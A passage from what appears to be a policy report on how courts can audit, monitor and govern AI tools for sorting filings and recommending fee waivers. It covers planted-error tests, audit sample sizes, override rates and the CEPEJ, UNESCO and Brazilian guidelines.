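A court can measure reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors in cases it gives them. X-ray security screening does this with software called Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and tells them at once whether they found or missed each one. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests a similar "mystery shopping" exercise with misleading data or outputs. The EDPS checklist includes regularly planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly staff respond, but only where the test harms neither individuals nor the operators' performance.

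For Tool B, the court could take closed files, change the names and details, and attach a wrong recommendation to refuse. The errors should resemble real ones, because clerks who spot a missing digit may still overlook a disability payment counted as income. Some test files should carry correct recommendations. Otherwise, a clerk who overturns everything would score 100%.

Reviewing 100 planted errors a year would take about 17 hours, and preparing them would take 50 hours at half an hour each. If clerks catch 80 of them, their true catch rate for errors of that kind probably lies between about 70% and 87%. If they catch 16 out of only 20, the range is roughly 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a good review step from a mediocre one. A small court should pool its results with those of other courts and should not rank individual clerks.

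The objections to planted cases are serious. A fictional application could trigger a real letter or distort the court's statistics, and a judge may object to having one in an official register. Staff may feel that management is trying to catch them out. The Dutch Data Protection Authority notes that monitoring can have a chilling effect, which can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly.

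A separate copy of the queue avoids the first problem, but clerks who know they are in a test will probably read more carefully than usual. Their score is then an upper limit, so if they catch 60% in the test, they are unlikely to do better in ordinary work. Staff will probably resent the tests less if they are told in advance that tests happen, get the answers straight afterwards and are not appraised on their scores.

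### Rotating reviewers

The EDPS checklist includes moving operators between tasks so that they don't become habituated, but does not specify how often. Design 2 needs about 22 reviews a day over 220 working days, which would take a little over three and a half hours each day. Two clerks could each do about half of that and spend the rest of the day on other work.

Rotation means training more people, and each of them gains experience more slowly. A clerk who reviews waivers one week in four may see too few misread disability payments to recognise a pattern. Short daily turns and a shared list of known errors address this better than long spells away from reviewing. A court with only one trained clerk may be unable to rotate, and would then have to exchange files occasionally with a neighbouring court instead.

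### A different design for Tool A

Having a person check every label would waste most of the time Tool A saves. Checking 100,000 filings a year at 30 seconds each would take 833 hours, mostly spent on labels that are right or that staff would correct anyway when they opened the filing.

Exception handling is a better fit. The software labels ordinary filings and sends the ones it cannot classify to a clerk. Kandikatla and Radeljić give an example from clinical trials, where a system processes most reports of non-serious side effects and flags problems such as coding discrepancies for a person to review. If Tool A flagged 5% of filings and a clerk spent a minute on each flagged filing, review would take 83 hours a year.

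This catches only the errors that the software flags as doubtful. According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that systems will hand unusual cases to humans. A clerk should therefore also check a random sample of the labels that Tool A did not flag. A 1% sample would take about eight hours. The EDPS points out that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and does not help people whose cases are not sampled.

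That is acceptable for a letter that spends a day in the wrong queue, but not for a defence or an objection to a payment order. The court should check for these before it gives judgment or allows enforcement against someone who appears not to have replied, because that is when a mistake would do harm. A simple program can look for anything that person has filed since receiving the claim, whatever its label, and stop the case if it finds something. A clerk then opens the remaining unlabelled or unmatched filings, because the program would miss a paper letter without a case number. If 2,000 cases a year reach this stage and each takes five minutes, the check takes 167 hours. With the exceptions and the sample, the total is about 258 hours, less than a third of the time needed to check every label.

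The court should also record the filing date when a document arrives, before Tool A labels it. A defence that arrives on time will then still count as on time, even if it spends a week in the wrong queue.

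## Checking the system in service: notice, challenges and audits

Once a decision has taken effect, a court usually learns of a mistake because the person affected objects. That depends on the person being able to see the mistake.

If Tool B counts a disability payment as income, a letter that gives the reason as "income above the limit" will look correct to most applicants. A letter that lists wages of €1,050, other payments of €210 and a limit of €1,200 lets the applicant spot the error. A refusal letter should contain:

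- every figure the decision relied on, with the document it came from;
- the rule that the applicant did not meet;
- the fact that software recommended refusal, and who made the decision;
- a phone number and postal address for someone who can change the result;
- the deadline for a challenge, and whether the time limit for suing keeps running in the meantime;
- the kind of new evidence that would help.

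In Brazil, the National Council of Justice requires courts to tell users in simple language that AI output is only advisory and that a competent authority always makes the final decision. This notice is useful background, but the list of figures will help an applicant more. The notice could also mislead people if the clerk approves recommendations without reading the file.

### How much AI use to disclose

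CEPEJ wants the parties to be told which elements of a decision were prepared with the help of generative AI. Brazil leaves this to the judge, but partly makes up for it by requiring the National Council of Justice to publish a list of every AI application that courts develop or use, with a plain description of each, its risk level and any suspension. The public can see from the list which tools exist, but not whether one affected a particular case.

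There are good arguments against disclosing trivial uses to the parties. If every letter carries a warning because software checked the spelling, people will stop reading the warnings, including the one about Tool B. A losing party might also challenge a sound decision because a program formatted it, and the court would spend time on a dispute that could not change the result. Office software now contains so many AI features that staff may not know when they have used one.

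The weakness of these arguments is that someone has to decide what is trivial. Even labelling a filing can matter, as when Tool A labels a defence as general correspondence. A notice that AI was used would not help that defendant much, though. A better receipt would read: "We have filed your document as general correspondence. If this is wrong, call this number." The defendant could then correct the error without knowing anything about the software.

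A court could list all its AI tools publicly and tell the parties about a tool whenever its output could have affected the result. Transcription tools would usually need only the public listing, unless the decision relies on a disputed passage of the transcript.

CEPEJ also wants procedural rules to specify when parties must disclose their own use of generative AI, with sanctions for hiding it. London's parking and traffic adjudicators put more emphasis on checking. The Environment and Traffic Adjudicators' *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) calls AI a legitimate research tool but asks parties to read in full any decision they cite. In one appeal, five of the seven cases cited did not exist and the other two were irrelevant. Disclosure would have alerted the adjudicator to the risk, but someone would still have had to look up the cases.

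### Reaching a person in time

Parking and traffic penalties in England and Wales show how a high-volume system can handle challenges. Councils and other authorities issue the penalties, and independent adjudicators hear appeals, which outside London go to the Traffic Penalty Tribunal. According to its *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), nearly 95% of appellants conduct their appeal fully online, and people who can't do so get help by phone, live chat or post. About a fifth of hearings took place by phone or video, and adjudicators decided the rest on the documents. The tribunal closed about 72% of cases within 28 days.

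It also turned away 1,367 appeals that year because they were late, came from the wrong person or lacked information. It tells people the reason so that they can correct the problem and try again. A court should also count the challenges to Tool B's decisions that it rejects for such reasons, because a confusing form can reduce the number of appeals as much as a more accurate tool can.

Deadlines are another barrier. In London, a motorist has 28 days to formally challenge a penalty with the authority and another 28 to appeal if the authority rejects the challenge. Someone who never received the papers can make a formal statement to a court, which halts enforcement and returns the case to the stage where communication broke down. The court does not check whether the statement is true, and the penalty remains in force. The Environment and Traffic Adjudicators received 5,755 referrals of this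 kind in 2024–25. In 773 cases they directed the motorist to pay because the motorist had not preserved the right to appeal.

Payment orders need a similar route for debtors who never received the warning. Accepting the debtor's statement at first carries some risk of abuse, but it stops enforcement while someone checks it.

### Correcting the same error in other cases

A successful appeal normally corrects only one decision. In London one adjudicator's ruling does not bind another, so a motorist with an identical penalty has to bring a separate appeal. Authorities did not contest 11,105 of the 19,625 appeals that motorists won in 2024–25, often without giving a reason. The Environment and Traffic Adjudicators want authorities to explain these decisions so that appellants can tell whether the authority would contest a similar case. An explanation would also help the authority identify other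 affected penalties. If it did not contest an appeal because a road sign was missing, everyone penalised at that spot has the same defence.

A court using Tool B is in a better position because it can search its own records. Suppose an applicant shows that the tool counted a disability payment as income. The court should:

1. correct that applicant's decision;
2. find every refusal in which the tool counted the same type of payment, going back to the software version that introduced the fault;
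3. have a clerk recalculate each application;
4. write to everyone who should have received a waiver, refund any fee they paid and reopen claims they gave up, where the law allows.

On the invented figures, the errors could affect up to 120 people a year, fewer if clerks had already corrected some of them. The search works only if the file records each item the tool counted. If the file holds only the total income, someone will have to reopen all 4,000 recommended refusals.

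### Why few appeals do not prove few errors

A court might take a low number of appeals as evidence that its system works. The parking figures show why it should not.

Moran (2025), in *Over 9.4m PCNs now issued in London annually*, reports that London authorities issued 9,462,185 penalty charge notices in 2024–25. The adjudicators registered 48,484 appeals, about 0.5% of the notices issued. Elsewhere in England and Wales the share was lower, at 0.19% of council tickets in 2018–19, according to the British Parking Association's *Local Authority*.

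Motorists who do appeal often win:

| | London, 2024–25 | England outside London, and Wales, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals decided | 43,193 | 21,514 |
| Appeals allowed | 19,625 (45%) | 7,152 (33%) |
| Allowed because the authority did not contest them | 11,105 | 4,831 |
| Appeals refused | 23,569 (55%) | 10,029 (47%) |

The remaining fifth of cases outside London ended in other ways, such as an order that both sides agreed to.

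The London appeal figures are compatible with a wide range of error rates. If every motorist with a wrong penalty appealed, the 19,625 successful appeals would mean that about 0.2% of penalties were wrong. If the penalties nobody appealed were wrong as often as those that reached an adjudicator, 45% would be wrong, or more than four million. Neither assumption is believable, and the figures do not show where the true rate falls between these two estimates.

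People who appeal are more likely to have good evidence, free time and confidence in dealing with officials, so they are not a random sample. Money also affects who appeals. Camden Council in London halves the penalty for anyone who pays within 14 days. It offers the discount again after rejecting an early informal challenge, but a motorist who takes the case further may end up paying twice as much. An innocent person who is unsure of winning may therefore sensibly pay.

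Most corrections also happen before a case reaches an adjudicator. Southend Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024* lists 6,405 penalties cancelled after informal challenges in 2024–25 and another 2,151 after formal ones. Only 54 cases went to the tribunal, where the council did not contest 17 and lost seven more. Tribunal results alone would therefore show 24 successful challenges and leave out more than 8,500 earlier ones. Some of those earlier cancellations may have been due to leniency, so their total is not a count of errors.

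Even a council's own records can be hard to interpret. Islington Council's *Islington Annual Parking Report 2024/25* shows that the number of penalties written off "for other reasons" rose from 1,677 to 28,378 in a year. The category combines mistakes by officers with notices that had become too old to enforce, so the increase could mean that officers made more mistakes or that the council cleared old notices. A court should record these two reasons separately.

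Changes in the success rate are also hard to interpret. The Independent reported that London motorists' success rate had fallen from 54.9% to 49.4%, figures that match the adjudicators' data for parking alone. London Councils, which represents the boroughs, saw the drop as a sign that boroughs were handling evidence and early challenges better. That may be right, but the number of appeals also rose by more than 13%, and if the additional appellants had weaker cases, the success rate would have fallen without any improvement by the boroughs.

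The Traffic Penalty Tribunal explains that its adjudicators must apply the law and cannot take mitigating circumstances into account. A refused appeal therefore shows that the penalty was lawful but does not show that it was fair.

Suppose clerks catch 80% of Tool B's wrong refusals, leaving 32 uncorrected each year, and one in four of those applicants objects. The court would receive eight justified challenges a year. If the number fell to four, the tool might have improved, or the new refusal letter might be harder to understand.

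Challenges are still useful leads, since a single letter can reveal a fault that affects hundreds of cases. But to estimate how common errors are, a court has to look at cases nobody complained about.

### Choosing an audit sample for Tool A

An audit sample is a random set of finished cases that somebody re-examines. For Tool A, an auditor reads a filing without seeing its label, decides what type of document it is, and then compares that answer with the label.

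The sample size depends on the error rate the court wants to be able to detect. If a share p of labels is wrong, one randomly chosen label is right with probability 1 − p. The probability that n labels are all right is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this probability must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

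Here ln is the natural logarithm, a standard calculator function. For an error rate of 1%, the result is 298.1, so the court needs 299 filings.

Auditors also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of them, an actual error rate of 1% looks like 0.8%. Using 0.008 in place of p raises the required sample to 373.

| Actual error rate | Filings needed if auditors notice every error | Filings needed if auditors notice 80% |
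|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

By the same formula, if auditors who notice every error find none in 300 filings, the court can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick approximation of this limit. If the auditors notice only 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.25%. A clean sample therefore never shows that the tool makes no errors. At a rate of 1%, Tool A would still mislabel 1,000 of its 100,000 filings a year.

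If the auditors find errors, the court can only roughly estimate the error rate. Nine errors in 300 filings, for example, give an estimate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 5.6%.

Court size makes little difference to the sample needed. A court with a million filings needs the same sample of 299 as one with 100,000. Only very small courts need fewer: with 400 filings a year, a sample of about 210 would be enough to detect an error rate of 1%.

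All of this assumes a random sample. The first 300 filings on a Monday morning are not one, because they may come mostly from law firms that file electronically over the weekend. The sample should also be spread over the year, because an annual audit could leave a fault undiscovered for months. The 1% check of labels that Tool A does not flag as doubtful covers about 950 filings a year, or 18 a week. If an update raised the error rate to 10%, one week's sample would have an 85% chance of including at least one error.

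### A separate sample for each group

A low overall error rate can hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose 5% of filings are handwritten, mostly by people without a lawyer, and a tool mislabels 10% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is just under 1%, which may seem acceptable.

A random sample of 300 filings would contain about 15 handwritten ones. There is a 21% chance that all 15 would be labelled correctly, in which case the auditors would see no sign of the problem. Even if they found one or two errors, they could not tell whether handwriting was the cause.

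The court should instead draw a separate random sample from the handwritten filings. If their error rate is 10%, checking 29 filings gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. To show that the rate is below about 1%, the court needs roughly 300 filings from each group it wants to assess. Four groups would require about 1,200 filings, which would take ten hours to check at 30 seconds each.

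For Tool B, re-reading the cases for four groups would take 200 hours, at ten minutes per case. CEPEJ calls for systematic monitoring for bias across all protected characteristics, which include religion, language and national origin. A small court may handle fewer than 300 applications a year from some of these groups, and often has no record of who belongs to them. It could combine its samples with those of other courts, or start with groups it can identify from the file, such as people who receive disability payments or need an interpreter.

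### How to read an override rate

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers depart from. It is as hard to interpret as the 95% acceptance rate of Spain's VioGén system. If clerks override 1% of Tool B's recommended refusals, the tool may be good or the clerks may be careless. A rate of 15% could mean that the tool is poor, that clerks distrust it without good reason, or that they are granting waivers for hardship, which the tool does not take into account.

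The parking adjudicators' figures are easy to misread in a similar way. In 2024–25 the Environment and Traffic Adjudicators received 2,224 requests to review their own decisions, and overturned 159, or 7%. This doesn't show that few of the challenged decisions were wrong, because a review can succeed only on limited grounds, such as new evidence that nobody could have known about. A decision that was simply mistaken might not qualify.

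To interpret an override rate, a court has to re-read some of the cases where clerks overrode the tool and some where they followed it. Suppose clerks override 200 of Tool B's 4,000 recommended refusals, or 5%.

1. An auditor re-reads 100 of the overrides and finds that 60 were right. This suggests that clerks corrected about 120 wrong refusals and mistakenly overturned about 80 correct ones.
2. An auditor re-reads 300 of the 3,800 refusals that clerks accepted and finds three that were wrong. This suggests that clerks missed about 38.
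3. Together, the results suggest that about 158 recommendations were wrong and clerks caught 120 of them, for a catch rate of 76%.

The work takes about 67 hours at ten minutes per case. Three errors in 300 could reflect anything from about 13 to 110 missed refusals in total, so the catch rate could lie between about 50% and 90%. That range is wide, but the court learns much more from it than from the 5%.

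A sudden change in the override rate deserves attention, whether the rate is high or low. If it falls from 5% to 2% in a month, the court should check whether the vendor has updated the software, an experienced clerk has left, or a manager has complained about the queue.

### When to reassess, suspend or end a system

Brazil's rule on periodic review of low-risk tools does not set an interval. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends reassessing substantial-risk systems every year and low-risk systems before renewing their contracts. A low-risk tool on a five-year contract could then go five years without a scheduled reassessment.

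Much depends on which events should trigger an immediate audit. The Council lists major updates or significant changes in what the system can do, a new use, performance problems, better alternatives and new concerns about rights. This list is sensible, but staff need a numerical threshold for "performance problems" to act on it.

A single error in an audit is usually not enough reason to suspend the tool. Suppose the court checks 80 of Tool A's labels a month and accepts an error rate of 1%. Even at exactly that rate, the sample will contain an error in more than half of all months. A threshold of four errors is more useful. The court would reach it in fewer than one month in 100 if the actual rate were 1%, and in 96% of months if the rate were 10%. Each error still needs correcting, and one that makes somebody lose their case may justify suspension on its own.

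Brazil's rules are more specific about what a court must do after finding a problem. If a court finds that a tool has a discriminatory bias or conflicts with the resolution's principles, the National Council of Justice requires the court to take corrective measures, which can include suspending the tool immediately. If the bias cannot be removed, the court must stop using the tool, cancel its registration and write a report explaining why. Courts must also stop using any tool that comes to fall under one of the prohibitions.

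The following triggers show how these rules could apply to Tools A and B. The numbers are illustrations, and each court would have to choose its own.

| What the court finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The vendor adds a new type of output, or staff find a new use for an existing one | Keeps the new function off until somebody has classified it |
| Four or more wrong labels in a month's sample of 80 | Suspends automatic labelling and looks for the cause |
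| Tool B misreads the same type of payment in two cases | Sends all applications with that payment to a clerk, without a recommendation |
| One group's error rate is clearly higher than the others' | Suspends the tool for that group until the vendor fixes the fault, and ends its use if the vendor cannot |
| A reassessment shows no improvement over clerks working alone | Ends the contract |

A court can stop using a tool only if it can manage without it. CEPEJ advises courts to stay able to go back to their previous systems if generative AI does not objectively improve the service, and to be able to change provider without losing functions. After three years with Tool A, few clerks may remember how to sort filings by hand. A court could preserve the skill by having staff sort one day's filings manually every few months, which would also give auditors new results to compare with the tool's.

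### When a sorting tool starts to recommend outcomes

A tool can move into a higher risk class without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose Tool A starts labelling filings by type in January. In March the vendor releases an update that adds a note, "possibly out of time", to filings that seem to have missed a deadline. Staff find the note helpful, and by June they have set up a separate queue for these filings. Clerks reject 95% of them, most in under a minute. In September another update changes the note to "recommend rejection".

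The September update clearly takes the tool from sorting to recommending, but the court should have acted in March. Whether a filing is late can depend on when the person received the claim and whether the rules allow an extension. In Brazil, a tool that answers such questions could move from the low-risk purpose of classifying documents to the high-risk one of applying the law to specific facts. The national committee could then reclassify it and order an impact assessment.

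The June stage is the hardest to detect because the software did not change, but clerks had begun to treat a note as a decision. A check of software versions would have missed this, but the logs would show a new queue, very short review times and a jump in rejections. An auditor could also ask the clerks what they do when they see the note.

The court can keep the tool's sorting function, switch off the note and classify the note as a separate use. It should then re-examine every filing that clerks have rejected since March after seeing the note, starting with defences, and contact the people whose filings were in time. Few of them are likely to have appealed, because a letter from the court told them they were too late.

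## Writing shared values into operational guidelines

A court may commit to fairness and human oversight in its policy without telling clerks what to do when a defence ends up in the wrong queue. An operational guideline covers that situation by setting out who does what, when and to what standard, and what happens if they do not.

### From a value to a rule

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a three-level hierarchy for turning values into design requirements. Values, such as fairness or privacy, are at the top. Norms are in the middle and are rules about what people should do or avoid for the sake of a value. Design requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough to build or check.

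For Tool B, the court might start with the value of individual attention, meaning that nobody should be refused a waiver until someone has considered their circumstances. One norm serving this value is that a person with the power to grant the waiver must read the applicant's evidence before refusing. A matching requirement is that the software will not issue a refusal until a clerk has opened every document.

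Each norm specifies a value and each requirement specifies a norm, so anyone can challenge either as a poor specification without rejecting the value. For example, a clerk can open 12 pages in ten seconds without reading any of them, so requiring the clerk to open the pages doesn't ensure that someone reads the file. Requiring the clerk to record which document decided the case would be better. People can also challenge the norm itself, because an applicant may care less about who reads the file than about the chance to explain it by phone.

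Two reasonable specifications of the same value can also conflict. To prevent discrimination, CEPEJ suggests that developers train models with fairness constraints, and gives two examples. Demographic parity requires a model to give favourable answers to each group at about the same rate, while equalised odds requires its error rates to be similar across groups.

Suppose Tool B handles 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 800 qualify in the first group but only 600 in the second. In both groups, the tool wrongly refuses 1% of those who qualify and wrongly grants 14% of those who do not. These equal error rates satisfy equalised odds, but the tool recommends 820 waivers in the first group and 650 in the second, so it fails demographic parity. To reach 820 in the second group, the court would have to grant 170 more waivers, at most six of them to people who qualify.

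For a waiver that depends on income, equal error rates are a better specification than demographic parity. The case for demographic parity is stronger if the record of who "qualifies" is biased, for example because clerks used to demand more proof from one group. If a court only tells its vendor to "avoid discrimination", the vendor has to choose between the two.

### Five parts of a usable rule

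An operational guideline needs:

- an owner, meaning a named post whose holder must act;
- a measure, meaning something a person can count;
- a threshold at which somebody has to respond;
- a record that shows whether they did;
- a consequence for the case or the tool if they did not.

The consequence of a missed review should usually apply to the case or the tool. If the only consequence is discipline for the clerk, a clerk short of time has a reason to fill in the record without doing the review.

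Courts write their rules at very different levels of detail. The District of Columbia Courts' *Guiding Principles and Actions* include the principle that AI should support "peaceful, fair and timely case resolution". Few people would disagree, but a clerk cannot use such a general principle to decide whether fairness or speed should come first when a fair decision takes longer.

The Paraguayan Supreme Court's rule is more specific and requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. Staff can follow it, although they still have to decide what counts as influence. Brazil's requirement to report adverse events to the national AI committee within 72 hours is nearly a finished rule. A court there would only need to add who sends the report and who does it when that person is away.

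Judge Henry Wingate introduced a review by a second law clerk in Mississippi. It is clear who is responsible for the review, but there is no consequence for skipping it. If the filing system rejected any draft without the second clerk's approval, staff could no longer post an unapproved draft by mistake.

Some courts present their rules as provisional. The Federal Court of Canada has "Interim Principles and Guidelines" on its use of AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*. Provisional rules make sense while the tools are changing, but a court would be more likely to revisit them if they had a fixed end date than if they were only labelled interim.

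### From principles to a framework in the United States

In June 2025, Law360's *Council On Criminal Justice, Rand Partner On AI Task Force* reported that the Council on Criminal Justice's new task force would agree on principles and then translate them into operational standards within 18 months. The council's *Principles for the Use of AI in Criminal Justice* (2025) appeared that October, and the framework followed in March 2026.

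| Principle | What the framework asks for | Gained | Lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and reliable | A pilot with written success criteria, then a formal decision to proceed or stop | A moment when somebody has to decide | Agencies choose how long a low-risk pilot lasts |
| Confidential and secure | Collect only necessary data, and reassess before any new use | A rule that an auditor can check | The principle lets people contest how an agency uses their data, but the main workflow has no step for this |
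| Effective and helpful | Define the problem and the improvement that would justify the cost | A test that comes before any sales pitch | Equal results at lower cost satisfy the principle, but count for less if only the agency benefits |
| Fair and just | Monitor performance across groups and investigate differences | A duty for every system, including low-risk ones | No size of difference that triggers action |
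| Democratic and accountable | Name responsible officials and publish reports on overrides | People whom the public can hold to account | "Binding policy guardrails" become recommendations |

Writing shared values into operational guidelines mainly helps by giving agencies a series of checkpoints. The Council on Criminal Justice tells an agency to pause if it cannot explain what problem it has or why AI would solve it better than the alternatives. If a vendor refuses the required contract terms, the agency should look for another vendor or reconsider using AI.

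The framework gives few numbers. Apart from the yearly reassessment of substantial-risk systems, its main workflow uses phrases such as "sufficient time" and "regular reports". This is reasonable for a national body writing for police, courts and prisons. The Council wants agencies to adapt the text, but an agency that copies it unchanged will still have no thresholds.

Translating the principles into guidelines also put one of the firmest at some risk. The Council on Criminal Justice accepts trade-offs but calls basic constitutional protections, due process rights, human dignity and the ban on unlawful discrimination inviolable. Under the framework, an agency that finds a risk to one of these may still proceed if it documents that it has fully mitigated the risk. The two documents are consistent only if the mitigation is complete, and the agency that wants the tool judges whether it is.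 Review by someone outside the agency would protect the principle better.

### From the European charter to guidelines for courts

The Council of Europe took longer and added an intermediate step. CEPEJ (2018) presented its ethical charter as the first European instrument to set out principles for the automated processing of judicial decisions and data. Its five principles are respect for fundamental rights; non-discrimination; quality and security; transparency, impartiality and fairness; and user control.

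Decision-makers in the courts needed more practical help. CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2025), first adopted in 2023, links 14 risks to the Charter's principles and contains 29 questions for whoever buys or develops a system. Nine of the risks fall under fundamental rights and only one under non-discrimination, so a court that weighted every risk equally would give little weight to discrimination.

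The wording of the user control principle changed from one document to the next. Under the charter, users should be informed and in control of their choices. The assessment tool describes a corresponding risk of "forced use", for example when the opt-out is missing or hard to reach. Under the December 2025 guidelines, judges may opt out of AI suggestions and need not justify departing from them. A court can now check whether an opt-out exists, but this protection covers only judges, and clerks make many of the smallest decisions. The guidelines also cover only generative AI, so they would not apply to a version of Tool B that only predicts whether an applicant qualifies.

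The most operational part of the guidelines is a plan for introducing AI in phases. After preparation and basic training, CEPEJ would have courts begin with administrative work, such as extracting names and dates from documents, and measure the effect on workload and user satisfaction. The second phase covers drafting help for routine orders, with an evaluation of bias and trials that compare work done with and without the tool. The last phase, which covers research for individual cases and proposed drafts, requires a positive evaluation of the earlier phases, separate approval for each part and a plan for reversing the change. The court still has to decide what counts as a positive evaluation, preferably before it sees the figures.

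In 2024, four countries tried the assessment tool on systems they already had or were about to introduce. *Report on the First Use of the Self-Assessment Tool for AI Systems* (Quiniou, 2025) describes these systems, which included an Italian program that assigns criminal cases, transcription systems in Spain and Estonia, and a French tool that removes identities from judgments. Respondents found the questionnaire easy to use, but some questions did not suit such low-risk systems. Quiniou recommends adding questions for low-risk systems and possibly splitting the questionnaire by risk level. A court assessing Tool A could follow that advice by asking, for example, what happens to a misfiled defence.

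The answers described some faults in the systems. The French tool had masked foreign place names less reliably than French ones, which could have harmed people living abroad. The team changed the model to rely more on document structure. Estonia reported that its system might have trouble with some dialects, although nobody had audited the model for bias. However, the participants had already examined their systems to some degree, so the questionnaire may only have recorded problems they already knew about. The trial also cannot show whether a bad answer would stop a purchase. The assessment tool's strongest response is advice to "reconsider deploying" the system.

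### UNESCO's advice for courts and for judges

UNESCO's final guidelines contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). The 2024 consultation draft had 13, followed by separate advice for courts as organisations and for the people who work in them. These examples come from the draft:

| Principle in the draft | What the court does | What the judge or staff member does |
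|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Ensures that people can intervene, and suspends a system that seems to cause harm while it investigates | Does not rely entirely on AI for the merits, or for procedural issues that may affect rights |
| Transparent use | Publishes a list of its systems and updates it at least once a year | States which tool and version they used, and marks generated text as a quotation |
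| Data protection | Bans or restricts tools whose providers train models on users' requests | Keeps personal and confidential data out of external tools |

The division is useful because people in different roles have to do different work to uphold the same value. For example, a judge cannot negotiate a vendor's terms of use but can check each quotation in a draft judgment, which a court administrator cannot do.

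In its draft, UNESCO advises that if a court has not assessed its AI systems, the court's individual members should choose tools that the provider or an outside expert has tested. But a clerk in a small court has little means of judging such a test. It would be safer for the court to prohibit unassessed tools for casework and appoint someone to answer staff questions.

The final guidelines also recommend that judicial authorities periodically assess how their members use AI, according to law firm Marval's note *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. Authorities can use these assessments to find out whether members follow the advice. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* explains that UNESCO intends the guidelines as a reference point for national and local rules. Local courts therefore still have to decide who is responsible and set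 specific figures.

### Who should agree the values

Constitutions, human rights conventions and statutes have already settled some of a court's values, so a local committee cannot vote to drop the right to be heard. The committee's job is to choose between lawful options, such as spending money on longer reviews or on a second notice to debtors.

The people affected by unnoticed errors should take part in that choice. For fee waivers, they are the litigants and the budget holder. Clerks know which documents the software often gets wrong, and they are blamed when a review goes wrong. Judges will want to protect their independence, and defence lawyers often see the same mistake in several clients' cases before the court does.

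Consultations tend to leave litigants out. UNESCO worked with judges, legal scholars, training institutions and technology experts, according to CADE. It also invited public comment on the draft, but only in English. The Council on Criminal Justice had formerly incarcerated people and civil rights advocates on its task force. For substantial-risk systems, the Council recommends an advisory committee with real authority to raise concerns, and suggests that agencies consider paying members. Payment matters for people who would otherwise lose a day's wages. A small court introducing Tool A does not need a committee, but it could ask a legal advice centre and two or three recent court users to read the draft guideline.

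When the group disagrees, it should first check whether the dispute is about values. A budget holder who says that three minutes per file is enough and a lawyer who wants ten may disagree only about how many more errors reviewers would catch with the extra time, which a pilot can measure. People can also support the same rule for different reasons. The lawyer may want refusal letters to list every figure so that clients can spot mistakes, and the budget holder may agree because clear letters lead to fewer phone calls.

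Some disagreements will remain. One named person, usually the head of the court, should settle them and publish the reasons, along with the rejected option and its drawbacks. The Council on Criminal Justice similarly asks teams to document which factors they weighted most heavily when the factors in its opportunity rating conflict. Anyone who was overruled can use such a record to reopen the question if the results are poor.

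The budget holder needs a defined role, because whoever controls the money can decide every other question. A fair arrangement is for the budget holder to set the total and the group to decide how to spend it. If the total does not cover the reviews the guideline requires, the court should introduce the tool on a smaller scale or wait.

### Speed against individual attention

Suppose the court has budgeted 800 hours a year for 4,800 ten-minute reviews of Tool B's recommendations. Applications then rise by a quarter, so 6,000 reviews are needed, which would take 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. Cutting each review to eight minutes would keep the total at 800 hours, and nobody outside the office would notice.

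If clerks spend ten minutes on each review, they can finish 22 cases a day, but about 27 arrive, so the wait grows by roughly five working days each month. Applicants complain about the wait and managers see the backlog on a chart, but no chart shows when a review is cut from ten minutes to eight. Without a rule, clerks will therefore be under pressure to shorten reviews.

Shorter reviews could be justified. After the increase, Tool B wrongly recommends refusing 200 applicants a year. If the catch rate fell only from 80% to 75%, ten more of them would lose a waiver, while thousands of people would avoid a longer wait. If it fell to 50%, 60 more would lose a waiver. The court has to test how many errors the shorter review catches before it can weigh the lost waivers against the longer waits.

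The court may also be able to avoid the choice. The extra 200 hours cost €8,000 at €40 an hour, or about 32 cents for each of the 25,000 applications. If the law allows, the court can stop the time limit for suing on the day an application arrives, so that no one loses a claim by waiting. Clerks can also take cases with approaching deadlines first, an order that does not depend on the tool's prediction.

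The guideline should state in advance which requirements the court will relax, and in what order, if these measures are not enough. For example, the court could first suspend the random review of recommended grants for up to two months, which risks only its own fee income. It could then let the wait grow to a stated limit. It would shorten the reviews only after testing the change and getting written approval from the head of the court.

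### Consistency against discretion

Two applicants each earn €40 more than the limit and have large medical bills. One clerk grants a waiver and another refuses. The applicant who was refused has a fair complaint, because the result depended on which clerk handled the file.

A fixed rule would solve this case but fail in others with equal hardship. The court could deduct documented medical costs above €50 a month from everyone's income, and software could apply the deduction. But someone in equal hardship because of funeral costs would soon apply, and a clerk following the rule would have to refuse them. If the court added funeral costs to the rule, the same problem would return with the next unusual case.

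CEPEJ's guidelines list decision consistency among the measurable improvements that generative AI should bring, and they also protect a judge's freedom to depart from AI output. A court would undermine that freedom if it measured consistency by how often people agreed with the tool, so it should compare people's decisions with each other instead.

One way to measure agreement is to give five clerks the same 20 borderline files and have them decide separately. Each file's score is the share of the ten possible pairs of clerks who agree. If four grant a waiver and one refuses, six pairs agree, so a single dissent lowers the score to 60%. A three-to-two split scores 40%. The score matters less than the reasons behind it, and complete agreement should not be the target, since all five clerks can make the same mistake.

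If the differences come from medical bills, the court can write a rule requiring clerks to consider documented medical costs. Clerks could still consider anything else that caused comparable hardship, as long as they recorded what it was. After a year, the court could read those records and add to the rule any reason that keeps appearing. This would make the rule more precise for cases that resemble each other while leaving clerks discretion over the rest.

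This approach takes more time than a fixed limit, and some inconsistency will remain. That is acceptable when assessing hardship, which varies from person to person, but not when adding up payslips, where there is only one correct total.

### Whether principles and measures change anything

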